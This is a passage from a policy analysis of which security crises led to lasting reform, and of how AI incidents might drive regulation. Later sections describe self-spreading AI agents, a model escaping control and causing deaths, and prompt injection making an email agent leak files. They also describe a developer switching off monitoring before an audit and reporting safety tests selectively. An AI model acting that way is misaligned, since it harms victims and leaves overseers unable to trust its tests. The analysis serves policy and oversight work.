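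| Response | Gatekeeper | Remedy ready beforehand | Who pays | How anyone checks | Repeated shocks | State after five and ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's development rules | None | Partly | Microsoft | Internal review before release | Yes | Compulsory at Microsoft at both dates, optional elsewhere |
| Breach-notification laws | None, but states can sue | Yes, in California | Companies that suffer breaches | Regulators and lawsuits, after the event | Yes | In most states at both dates, later in all |
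| Card-data standard (PCI DSS) | Card networks | Yes | Mostly shops and processors | Yearly assessment or self-certification | Yes | In force at both dates |
| Chip-card liability shift | Card networks | Yes, in Britain | Banks and shops | Every disputed purchase | Yes | In force at both dates |
| Certificate Transparency | Browser makers | Partly | Certificate authorities, log operators, browser makers | Browser, at every connection | Yes | Partly enforced after five, general rule in Chrome and Apple's software after ten |
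| Open-source funding | None | No | Donors, when willing | Nobody | Yes | Irregular at both dates |
| US supplier statements | Government as buyer | Partly | Suppliers | Nobody | Yes | Withdrawn soon after five |
| Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative | None in practice | Yes, at competitors | Microsoft | Company's own reports | Yes | Not yet five years |
| Response to the Hugging Face intrusion | None so far | Partly | AI developers | Company monitoring, with outside audits promised | Yes | Too recent |
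| Response to AI-found flaws and weak encryption | NSA, for the most sensitive networks | For encryption, yes | Everyone who must patch or switch | No general check | Yes | Too recent |
| Response to AI-assisted attacks | None | Partly | Mostly victims | Nobody | Yes | Too recent |
| Chatbot laws | None, but states and users can sue | Yes | Chatbot companies | Lawsuits, and yearly reports from 2027 | Yes | Too recent |

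The notification laws, the card standard, the liability shift and Certificate Transparency all meet the test for lasting change. Microsoft's development rules meet it inside Microsoft, but open-source funding and the supplier statements do not meet it.

The column on checking comes closest to separating the responses that lasted from the two that failed, because nobody checked compliance with those two. The notification laws are nearly an exception, since no state has repealed its law even though a company that conceals a breach may never be caught.

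### Gatekeepers and automatic checks

Certificate Transparency is the best evidence that a gatekeeper can drive adoption when it can check compliance automatically. Measurements by Stark and colleagues show that logging grew quickly in 2015 and 2016, as Chrome introduced its first two requirements, then levelled off until shortly before Chrome's general rule of 2018. If alarm over DigiNotar had been driving adoption, growth should have been fastest in 2011 and 2012.

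The size of the penalty mattered too. Chrome's first penalty was mild: it stopped showing the customer's name beside the web address. Large authorities complied almost completely, but one of Verizon's businesses issued 8,550 of its 8,556 extended-validation certificates between January 2015 and July 2018 without embedding signed timestamps from the certificate logs. Websites could still supply the timestamps separately. Once Chrome began refusing noncompliant connections, nearly all connections covered by the rule complied.

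The payment card standard had a gatekeeper but relied on periodic audits, and Hannaford and Heartland were both certified as compliant while thieves were in their networks. The standard has still lasted more than twenty years, so a gatekeeper can apparently keep a rule in force without knowing how well companies follow it.

A gatekeeper's rule seems to last as long as the gatekeeper has its own reason to want it. Google had been the main target of the attack in Iran, and the card networks' member banks lost money to fraud. The US government also had a gatekeeper's power, as one of the largest software buyers in the world, but the officials who cancelled the supplier statements had inherited them from an administration they opposed.

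Relying on a few gatekeepers means that a single decision can affect many websites. Stark and colleagues calculated that if Chrome had disqualified two particular logs in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular websites, or 12 percent of those that complied, would have needed new certificates or new promises from other logs.

### Commercial fear

Fear of losing customers is a good explanation for why Microsoft stopped work on Windows for two months in 2002, when no law or gatekeeper forced it to, but it doesn't explain what came later. In 2014 Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group, though the executive in charge said the team would remain responsible for the development rules across the company. Microsoft (2014) said the move would bring the team closer to the engineers and speed up decisions. Ten years later the Cyber Safety Review Board described a corporate culture that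 "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management" (quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*). Nobody has shown that the reorganisation caused the later failures.

The fear probably wore off partly because customers could no longer see the problem. A company with Code Red on its servers knew what damage the worm was doing, but a company whose e-mail is in Microsoft's cloud cannot tell how old the signing keys are. The development rules outlasted the fear and stayed in force for two decades, probably because training and reviews had become part of ordinary work. Commercial fear therefore explains why Microsoft started the programme, but not why the programme survived or why there was a decline elsewhere in the company.

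Shareholders do not apply steady pressure either. Share prices fall after a company discloses its first hacking incident, but Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that the reaction is short-lived. Related research at the University of Warwick, reported in CFO magazine, put the average effect at three days. Chief executives' total pay tended to rise in the years after a breach, so the departure of Target's chief executive was unusual.

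### Ready remedies, repeated shocks and who pays

An industry can respond quickly to a crisis when a remedy already exists. Visa had set its deadline for chip cards two years before the Target breach, and approved replacements already existed when the weaknesses in encryption became known. But companies and programmers do not always adopt an available remedy. Microsoft's main competitors redesigned their systems after the attacks of 2009, but in 2023 Microsoft still lacked safeguards they used. Some programmers still download the flawed version of Log4j, although a safe one is free.

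Repeated attacks could explain why Microsoft's response to the Windows worms lasted, since each worm led the company to add something to its programme. Open-source software has also had repeated shocks, with Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor, but the pledges that followed the first two shrank or lapsed. The difference may be that Microsoft could decide for itself, while each company that uses open-source code can wait for the others to pay. Timing may also matter, since Microsoft faced four worms in 25 months, while more than seven years passed between Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Two cases aren't enough to show which factor matters more.

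The liability shift for chip cards is the clearest success for the idea that the party able to prevent a loss should bear it. Shifting liability works best when the liable party can buy an effective defence. Online merchants bore most of their own fraud losses but had nothing as good as the chip, and they fared worse. Certificate Transparency worked without a liability shift. Certificate authorities paid to log their certificates because Chrome would otherwise reject them, even though the people whose e-mail the attackers read were Google's users.

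### Why rules loosen when attention fades

Financial regulation has a longer record of reform after crises than computing does. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) describes a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crash enrages the public, legislators pass strict laws, and the industry gradually loosens them once people stop paying attention. Coffee traces the pattern back to 1720, when the South Sea Company's shares collapsed and Parliament banned joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter.

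The American financial laws passed after the crash of 1929 survived largely intact for about half a century. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, began to weaken within a few years. Regulators drafted limits on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them. By 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold for the closest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) writes that a new law is usually followed by equivocal implementation, then tepid enforcement, then erosion of the law itself. His explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Banks are few and well funded, and each knows what a rule costs it. The people a rule protects are numerous and poorly organised, and each has little at stake. They can win while they are angry, but the banks keep lobbying afterwards.

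The supplier statements went through all three, with a late form, no checks on the completed ones and finally cancellation.

Certificate Transparency, by contrast, grew stricter for fourteen years, while most of the public forgot DigiNotar or had never heard of it. Olson's reasoning can also explain this, because the browser makers who wanted the rule were few and well funded. If that is right, a rule is most likely to fade when the best-organised party is the one that has to obey it.

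Coffee also thinks the laws of the 1930s lasted because the crash had produced vivid villains whose conduct the reforms addressed. DigiNotar fits that pattern because it was a careless certificate authority and the new rule bound certificate authorities. SolarWinds does not, because the villains were Russian spies and the paperwork fell on American software companies.

Europe was slower than the United States to pass reforms after 2008, but by 2018 it had not undone them. Coffee suggests this is because no single party or election controls the European Union. The American breach-notification laws are similarly protected, because a company that wanted them repealed would have to win in fifty legislatures or persuade Congress to override them all. For the same reason, the Cyber Resilience Act will probably be harder to reverse than the American supplier rule was.

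However, the theory is hard to disprove. Coffee's own examples lasted from a few years to about a century, so anyone can say that the retreat from a rule still in force has not started yet. Coffee himself thinks this may be true in Europe.

Some scholars argue instead that laws passed in a panic are so badly made that they should be discouraged. Coffee accepts that such laws often contain mistakes, but says that legislators and regulators usually correct them quickly. A 2002 accounting law, for example, made audits too expensive for small companies, and officials soon relaxed the requirement. Loosening a rule can therefore be a sensible way to fix it. The White House budget office, however, dropped the general requirement for supplier statements instead of fixing the form.

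### How fragile executive orders are

Most presidential orders survive, even though a successor can easily cancel them. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) found that about 75 percent of the orders issued between 1937 and 2021 had never been revoked. Orders with immediate consequences for government property or staff, such as handing over land, were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked than others, because cancelling them changes little. When the presidency changes party, the new president mostly revokes orders whose effects are continuing and can still be changed.

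The supplier statements were a demand of that kind, since officials had to keep collecting forms. The 2021 order behind them is formally still in force, but the budget office cancelled the memos that put the demand into practice. A study that counts only formal revocations would list the order as still in effect, so the 75 percent figure probably makes presidential policies look more durable than they are.

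In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that policies last when they lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse, and when they create groups with a stake in keeping them. *Persistent unilateral action* similarly argues that a president acting alone can change policy for good by strengthening the interest groups that favour the change. A shop that has bought chip terminals gains nothing by going back to the magnetic stripe. But suppliers could stop signing statements the day the rule ended, and the statements had created no group with much to lose.

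Patashnik also cited research finding that government programmes have a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or abolished in each of their first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths change or disappear within the decade. Those that survive it are much safer, and only about 15 percent of programmes end within twenty years. Downs's claim that institutions "almost always persist" holds up fairly well for ordinary programmes, though he was writing about those created at the height of public alarm.

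### Whether organisations learn from breaches

Research on hospitals suggests that waiting for a breach is a poor way to learn, though an organisation might improve after one without any rule requiring it. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared proactive security spending, made before an incident, with spending in response to one, using data on 2,386 American healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009.

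They used a Cox proportional hazard model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. In simplified form:

risk at time *t* = baseline risk at time *t* × exp(*a* × proactive investment + *b* × reactive investment + other factors)

The risk here is the chance that an organisation will have a security failure at a given moment if it has not had one so far. A negative *a* means that proactive investment lowers the risk. Suppose *a* were −0.1 and investment meant the number of protective measures. One additional measure would multiply the risk by exp(−0.1), or about 0.90, and five would multiply it by about 0.61. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

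Kwon and Johnson found that proactive security investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones and were more cost-effective. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* adds that the breaches were smaller and cost less to notify people about. It notes that this contradicts earlier work, which held that organisations overspend when they invest before knowing which threats are real. In the essay *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (2013), Johnson told hospital managers to "stop chasing the past".

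Part of the difference may come from the hospitals themselves rather than the timing. A hospital that buys protection before an attack is probably better run in other ways, and one that spends after a breach has already shown some weakness. Still, the result fits the older cases, since Microsoft's security team and Google's catalogue of certificates both existed before the crises that made them important.

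The study also found that proactive investment was less effective when outside pressure prompted it, perhaps because managers aimed to satisfy the requirement instead of studying their own risks. This is a problem for reformers because outside pressure also kept several of the lasting responses in force.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies change after an attack. It matches each of 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not been attacked. It then counts how many of five basic security functions, such as detecting an intrusion or recovering from it, each organisation had at least one product for.

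| Average number of functions covered | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked organisations | 1.54 | 2.42 | +0.88 |
| Similar organisations, not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 | +0.42 |

The attack seems to account for the difference between the two changes, which is a little under half a function. The rest would probably have happened anyway. The count covers what organisations installed but doesn't measure whether it kept intruders out. It also ends two or three years after the attacks, which is too early to show whether the effort lasted.

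A breach can also make a company unhelpfully cautious. In *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that companies spent more intensively on information technology after a breach but cut back on new technology. If those cuts include replacements for old and vulnerable systems, they could leave a company less secure.

*Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,488 breach records from 2010 to 2016, of which 267 were repeats at the same organisation. The interval before the next breach was longer in states that required companies to notify credit bureaus and shorter where they had to notify the attorney general. The shorter interval seems at odds with Kesari's finding that reporting to a regulator lowered identity theft. The most likely reason for it is that a company that must report to the attorney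 general has more trouble keeping a second breach quiet. The results were preliminary, and they reveal little about the effect of having a notification law at all, because over 98 percent of the records came from states that had one.

### Rules that last without reducing harm

A rule can stay in force for decades and achieve little. The card-data standard has lasted, but nobody has measured how much theft it prevents. The notification laws have also lasted, and by the best estimates they have modestly reduced identity theft. Chip cards did better, sharply reducing counterfeit fraud in shops, though some of the thieves moved online.

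Banking has the same problem on a larger scale. Coffee worries that the 2010 reforms are eroding, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* cites work by Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers that found the reforms had no material effect on key measures of banks' risk-taking. If Sarin and Summers are right, keeping every rule would not have made the banks much safer.

One reason is that organisations can comply in form only. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish hospitals that adopt security practices symbolically from those that adopt them in substance, and find that this difference affects how much hospitals benefit from their security spending. Symbolic adoption is easy when the requirement is a yearly certificate or a signed statement, and much harder when it is a terminal that has to read a card's chip.

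A response can also end while its effects last. Microsoft's halt to Windows development lasted two months, but it led to a version of Windows Server with far fewer serious flaws reported in its first year. Similarly, some suppliers may have protected their build servers before signing the government's form, and they are unlikely to undo that work now that the form is optional.

### What these cases cannot prove

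Five yes-or-no causes can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only eight responses from before the AI cases. Several causes also tend to occur together. For example, a browser maker will not enforce a rule that certificate authorities cannot follow, so when a gatekeeper succeeds, a workable remedy usually exists too. The table therefore cannot show how much each contributed.

The cases are also famous. Patashnik warned that people believe government programmes are immortal because they remember the survivors. For the same reason, crises that led to nothing are under-represented here, even with the failures included. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, so it is tempting to write "partly" wherever that helps the argument.

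None of the cases has a proper control group, and that can mislead. Without matched organisations for comparison, Hajizada and colleagues would have credited the attacks with nearly twice the change. For chip cards, we can't observe what would have happened in the United States if thieves had never broken into Target. Reforms already under way make the effect of a crisis even harder to judge. California's notification bill, Visa's deadline and Google's catalogue of certificates all came before the crises that people associate with them, and some version of each reform might have gone ahead regardless.

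Comparisons within a single case are more trustworthy because they hold more of the circumstances constant. After the Target breach, petrol stations and other shops each kept to their own chip-card deadline, and after the DigiNotar breach, most certificate authorities began logging certificates only when Chrome was about to penalise them. In both cases, enforcement explains the companies' changes better than alarm does, but both industries had a strong gatekeeper, which AI does not yet have.

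## Which AI incidents could bring comparable change

A bad enough incident might lead to the creation of the gatekeeper that AI lacks, or persuade someone who already has a gatekeeper's power to use that power. People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years about what such an incident would have to look like, mostly by comparing AI with nuclear power and other fields that have had famous disasters.

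### What makes a warning shot work

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Common Dreams quoted Theo Bearman, a former AI policy official in the British government, calling it "a quintessential warning shot". Some campaigners had been hoping for such an event. Elmore (2025), who also supports AI safety, had already dismissed that hope in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* as a fantasy of "easy, free support" for the cause.

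Disasters in other fields have led to international agreements, but these varied in speed and strength. The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 led to two binding treaties within five months, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on providing help after it. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty two years later, though scientists had described the danger in 1974 and the chemical industry had held off regulation for a decade. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

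Five conditions seem to distinguish the quick agreements from the slow or weak ones:

1. An international body with technical experts could already bring governments together.
2. The cause was clear.
3. The harm crossed borders.
4. The main governments had compatible interests.
5. A remedy was ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the fallout that reached Scandinavia could have come from only one place. In the ozone case, the chemical company DuPont went from opposing regulation to supporting it because it had developed profitable substitutes. With so few cases, five conditions can be made to fit almost anything, but they still show how far AI is from a treaty. The Hugging Face intrusion had a clear cause but lacked most of the other conditions.

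Advocates of halting AI development set stricter conditions. They think an incident must come early enough to matter and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and respond by opposing further development instead of demanding more AI for protection. An engineered pandemic would probably not meet these conditions, because people might never prove that AI had helped make the virus, and governments would want AI to help find a vaccine. These advocates think it quite plausible that no warning shot will bring an adequate response.

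Some people would also be hard to persuade. Forecasters who doubted that AI threatens humanity said they would raise their estimate of the risk of a final catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.25 percent after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60 percent of Americans to about 45 percent, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*. Earlier American accidents had killed people but drawn much less attention. The essay attributes the difference partly to luck, since *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before. The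 plant's owner also kept giving reassurances that it then had to withdraw.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* uses this history to predict that a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory would lead to substantial limits on research. Just Security similarly warned in 2025 that a single large disaster could stall American AI. The usual objection is that COVID-19 did far more harm than Three Mile Island but left governments little better prepared for the next pandemic.

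Accounts of the official reforms after Three Mile Island differ. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and began calculating the probability of particular accidents. But *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* cites internal NRC reports that the commission often failed to inspect plants at all, or did not understand what it saw. The two accounts may describe different years. The *Lessons* essay gives more credit to the industry's own inspectors.

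Plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that they saw themselves as "hostages of each other", because one more accident anywhere could ruin them all. INPO inspects plants, grades them and shares what it learns. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but the industry's mutual insurer and the NRC give it stronger leverage. The insurer, which the plant owners control, sells policies only to INPO members. The NRC can revoke a licence, and INPO once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the commission.

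Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, 47 years after its founding. The NRC's chairman called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Members have a commercial reason to accept them. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

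An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be harder to run. Electricity companies mostly served separate territories, so they lost little by showing one another their weaknesses, while AI developers compete for the same customers and already face an antitrust suit. New companies also keep entering the AI industry, and INPO is having trouble with newcomers too. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor was in INPO's programme for suppliers.

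A proposal published in Lawfare would deal with part of the problem by giving AI an industry body like FINRA, which writes binding rules for American stockbrokers subject to government approval. Trout would instead require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that could inspect them. He works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea, but he concedes that Three Mile Island had liability insurance before the accident.

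### The long wait for a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

People have long expected a decisive disaster in computer security. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a phrase already in use for years. RUSI's *AI and Cyber*, a commentary from early 2025, traces the fear to two RAND Corporation analysts who announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming. It argues that people went on expecting a "big one" whatever the evidence showed, and that AI was attracting similar exaggeration. It was right about the persistent expectation of a disaster, though its doubts that AI would change the balance between attack and defence look weaker after what models did in 2026.

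The lasting reforms in computing came from relatively small events. DigiNotar's intruder made a few hundred fraudulent certificates, and Slammer destroyed no data. People who wait for an AI Pearl Harbor before acting may miss several incidents of this size, which have led to lasting reform more often.

### An attack that spreads by itself

Seven kinds of AI incident deserve separate forecasts, because a different party could force a change in each.

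Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, uses them to run more copies of itself, and moves on to the next company. The Slammer worm could exploit only one flaw, but an agent could look for another wherever the first had been patched. If the copies depend on a commercial model, its developer or a cloud provider can close the accounts they use. If they run a freely downloadable model on hacked machines, the owners have to remove them one machine at a time.

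The public reaction would depend on what stopped working. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline reached only its billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

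Most of the remedies are familiar, such as faster patching and networks that keep an intruder in one place. An attack that halted work at many firms would therefore probably lead to a rush of patching and large purchases of AI for defence, and most of the anger would probably be directed at the attackers. The lasting changes will probably be the protections that cloud providers turn on for everyone, as Microsoft did with the Windows firewall. A law passed within a year that made developers liable for attacks that criminals launched with their models would count against this forecast.

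### A leak by a company's own agents

An AI agent that answers customers' e-mail may be able to open every customer's file. An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary message, and the agent may follow them and send the files out.

State notification laws already cover such a leak, and attorneys general and courts can punish the company that lost the data. The leak would probably lead to notification letters, lawsuits, a settlement, and new contract terms in which large buyers limit what AI agents may open. Judging by the notification laws' record, this would improve safety slightly.

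A large leak through an AI agent would have a larger effect if the cost fell on whoever could most cheaply have limited the agent's access. Sometimes that is the company using the agent, and sometimes it is the developer that sold it with broad access by default. Existing law mostly holds the company using the agent liable. If the developer paid most of the settlement after such a leak, the forecast of a small effect would probably be wrong.

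### A flaw in a model that thousands of products share

A flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of products at once, as the flaw in Log4j did. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every customer in an afternoon, which Log4j's maintainers could not do. Downloaded models are more like Log4j, because old copies stay in use. A flaw can't be patched if it is a tendency that the model learned in training and nobody knows how to remove.

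Switching the model off is a crude remedy, as customers found when Fable 5 was recalled in June. Tapestry Networks (2026), summarising a discussion among senior business leaders, warned that "access granted today may not be available tomorrow". After a serious shared failure, large buyers would probably be the ones to force change, by demanding a list of the models inside each product and a second supplier in reserve. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act should help keep the lists in use, and buyers will keep a second supplier for as long as they remember the outage or their contracts require one.

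However, buyers cannot inspect the model itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that nobody can fully trust an audit of a product unless someone has audited the model underneath. If most large buyers still depended on a single model two years after such a failure, that would count against this forecast.

### Theft of a leading model

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file can run the model without its safeguards. The developer cannot revoke a stolen copy the way a certificate authority can revoke a certificate. A chip supplier or cloud provider can refuse to serve the thief, but the thief can still run the model on chips they already own.

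The theft of a developer's secrets is the incident most likely to bring strict rules quickly. The remedy is ordinary, though expensive, security. Developers already want their secrets protected, so they, the best-organised party, would support the rules instead of trying to weaken them. The US government would treat the theft as a national security matter and could attach conditions to its contracts.

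The US response to distillation, a lesser form of copying in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers, has so far been mild. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would have NIST write guidance on it. Distillation yields only an imitation, so the response to it may not predict much about the response to outright theft. But if a foreign state stole a leading model and the security rules were still voluntary a year later, the forecast that such a theft would make them mandatory would have failed.

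### Deaths or physical damage

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked into the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) reproduces CNN's story about the incident.

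If people had died, the chatbot's developer could have blamed the analyst, and the analyst could have blamed commanders who acted on one report. Blame for sabotage of a power station might be even harder to assign, because investigators would have to determine whether the cause was an attacker, an operator's mistake or a model acting on its own. When an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not clear at first whether AI was involved.

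If investigators did trace deaths to a model that had escaped its developer's control, the response would probably be the strongest of the seven. Governments could act immediately. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on criteria it had not specified. Congress would have drafts to choose from. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes two ways to vet models before release, either through CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, or through private verification organisations that appear in draft bills.

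Insurers are a weaker gatekeeper because a developer can go without cover unless the law requires it. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. To last, the new rules would need a statute and an investigator with the power to demand records, as air-crash investigators have. The forecast is that a binding federal law would follow within about a year. If an official finding that a model had killed people led only to hearings and voluntary promises over the next year, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

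### Harm without an event

Some harms build up gradually, without a single major incident. People might slowly lose work to AI, or come to rely on it for decisions they can no longer check. Police drones followed a similar pattern. Their use to drop tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused anger locally but no lasting response.

Change would probably start in the courts, because one plaintiff can turn a gradual harm into an event, as Megan Garcia's lawsuit did for the harm chatbots can do to teenagers. Remedies would depend on the harm, and the likely outcome is a patchwork of state laws on harms that have sympathetic victims and are inexpensive to fix. Like the notification laws, these would be hard to repeal all at once, but they could easily miss the larger problem. Job losses may be an exception, since the people affected can vote together without a lawsuit or a scandal. If Congress passed a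 major law on AI and employment without a lawsuit or scandal prompting it, that would show that this forecast relied too much on events.

### An auditor that passed a dangerous system

Under the White House accord, six companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) objects that it has no effective enforcement.

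Suppose one of those auditors reports in 2027 that a developer monitors all its high-risk tests. Four months later, agents from an unmonitored test break into a hospital's network, and it turns out that the developer had switched monitoring off for its largest runs before the auditor arrived.

DigiNotar had passed its audits too. Browser makers expelled DigiNotar but not its auditors, and then built a way to detect false certificates without relying on auditors. The equivalent for AI would be a public, checkable record of tests and incidents.

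Better audits alone would not be enough, at least for some time. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An auditor hired today will therefore have to take much on trust. The audit's conclusions could also become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

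A log could fix some of this. Before each safety test, the developer would submit hashes of the test plan and the model's weights, then add the result afterwards. As with certificate logs, nobody could alter or remove an entry undetected, and the developer could keep the details secret from everyone but the auditor.

The most useful effect would be to expose selective reporting. If a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of passing a test, a developer that runs the test five times has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83), and it could publish only that result. If it has to log each run before starting, readers will see all five attempts and can ask about the other four.

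But a developer could run the test privately first, without logging it. Browsers reject an unlogged certificate, whereas an unlogged test leaves no mark on the model that customers use. Site owners can also recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they requested, but nobody outside an AI company has a list of the tests it should have run. Even a perfect log could not show that a test measured the right thing, or that a model that behaved well under test would behave well elsewhere. To prevent developers from running tests privately first, an outside body would have to choose some of the tests and run them itself.

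Incidents suit a public record better because someone other than the developer often notices them. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood what had happened. If victims and developers both had to file reports, a victim's report with no matching one from the developer would show that the developer either didn't know about the incident or had concealed it. The record would still miss incidents that no victim noticed, like some of those Anthropic found in its own records. At present the record depends on voluntary disclosure. *The Courtesy Regime* argues that no law required OpenAI or Hugging Face to disclose anything in July, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) made the same complaint about AI companies in general.

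Someone must also be able to punish the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They would also limit companies' ability to shop around for a friendly auditor. If there are only a few qualified auditors, expelling one could leave several developers without a valid audit. Visa faced the same difficulty with Heartland. Browser makers avoided it with Entrust by refusing only new certificates, and an audit board could similarly refuse only an auditor's new reports.

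The scandal would probably end that auditor's AI business and lead to stricter audit standards within a year, since the proposals are already written. Those standards would last only if somebody refused models without a valid audit. The best candidates are federal agencies that buy models, cloud providers that host other companies' models, and insurers. According to Fortune, insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment to base policies on. Even the first part of this forecast would be wrong if, a year after the scandal, the same auditor were still signing reports and large buyers were still accepting them.

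### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Banks already had chip technology for payment cards when they were given a deadline to adopt it, but nobody has a complete remedy for a model that pursues a goal by means its developer would forbid. A rule can require developers to monitor and isolate their models, but it cannot yet require them to make a model reliably obedient. A gatekeeper would therefore be enforcing partial protections and might have to change them often.

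The AI industry would also have less time to change its practices. Chrome's general rule on certificates came seven years after DigiNotar. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier only while its performance is within a year of the best, so a seven-year rollout would span many generations of models. Their scheme also leaves out most of what matters for openly released models, which no gatekeeper can recall.

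Rivalry between countries makes rules harder to keep, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is obeying a limit has a reason to ignore it. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that AI development poses a verification problem unlike those of earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

One encouraging difference is that a handful of companies build the leading AI models, and they depend on a few chip suppliers and cloud providers. Open-source software never had such obvious places to apply pressure. But these suppliers have no motive of their own to restrict their customers, since every restriction would cost them sales.

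### Whether ordinary security would be enough

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the testing failures of 2026 to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people overseeing them. In his view, cybersecurity standards that had existed for years would have prevented them. He suggests that Congress set up a system for reporting incidents.

He is right about much of the problem. Ordinary security would stop many self-spreading attacks, leaks and thefts, and would contain much of the misbehaviour by agents. In October, agencies led by CISA and the NSA also published the government's most detailed advice yet on securing test environments, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

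But that advice is voluntary, and in the older cases people often ignored sound advice until somebody enforced it. If the standards were years old and the leading laboratories had not followed them, that is an argument for making them mandatory. Security standards also do less to stop an agent that misuses legitimate access, such as one inside a hospital's scheduling system, which could do harm without breaking out of anything.

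### The wrong remedy, or a faster race

In May 2026, the White House was considering stricter oversight after the Mythos announcement. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, urged it to spend some time "watching and learning" before imposing inflexible rules. The overnight restrictions on Fable 5 came five weeks later and followed no published rule. A discussion summarised by Tapestry Networks suggests that they also increased other countries' desire for their own AI. If more countries had their own leading models, any future agreement would have to cover more developers.

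An AI incident that warns of a worse disaster might not even slow the companies that saw it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a disaster hurts the winner and the loser of the race equally, so the harm doesn't affect either company's decision about whether to lead. In a simplified example with invented numbers, winning is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and the incident convinces both companies that each would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead of 200. Each would lose that amount whether it won or came second, so winning is still worth 100 more.

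| What a company believes | Expected result if it leads | If its rival leads | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs 200, with a 20% chance whoever leads | 60 | −40 | 100 |
| Disaster costs 1,000, with a 20% chance whoever leads | −100 | −200 | 100 |
| Disaster costs 200, with a 10% chance if it leads and 30% if its rival does | 80 | −60 | 140 |
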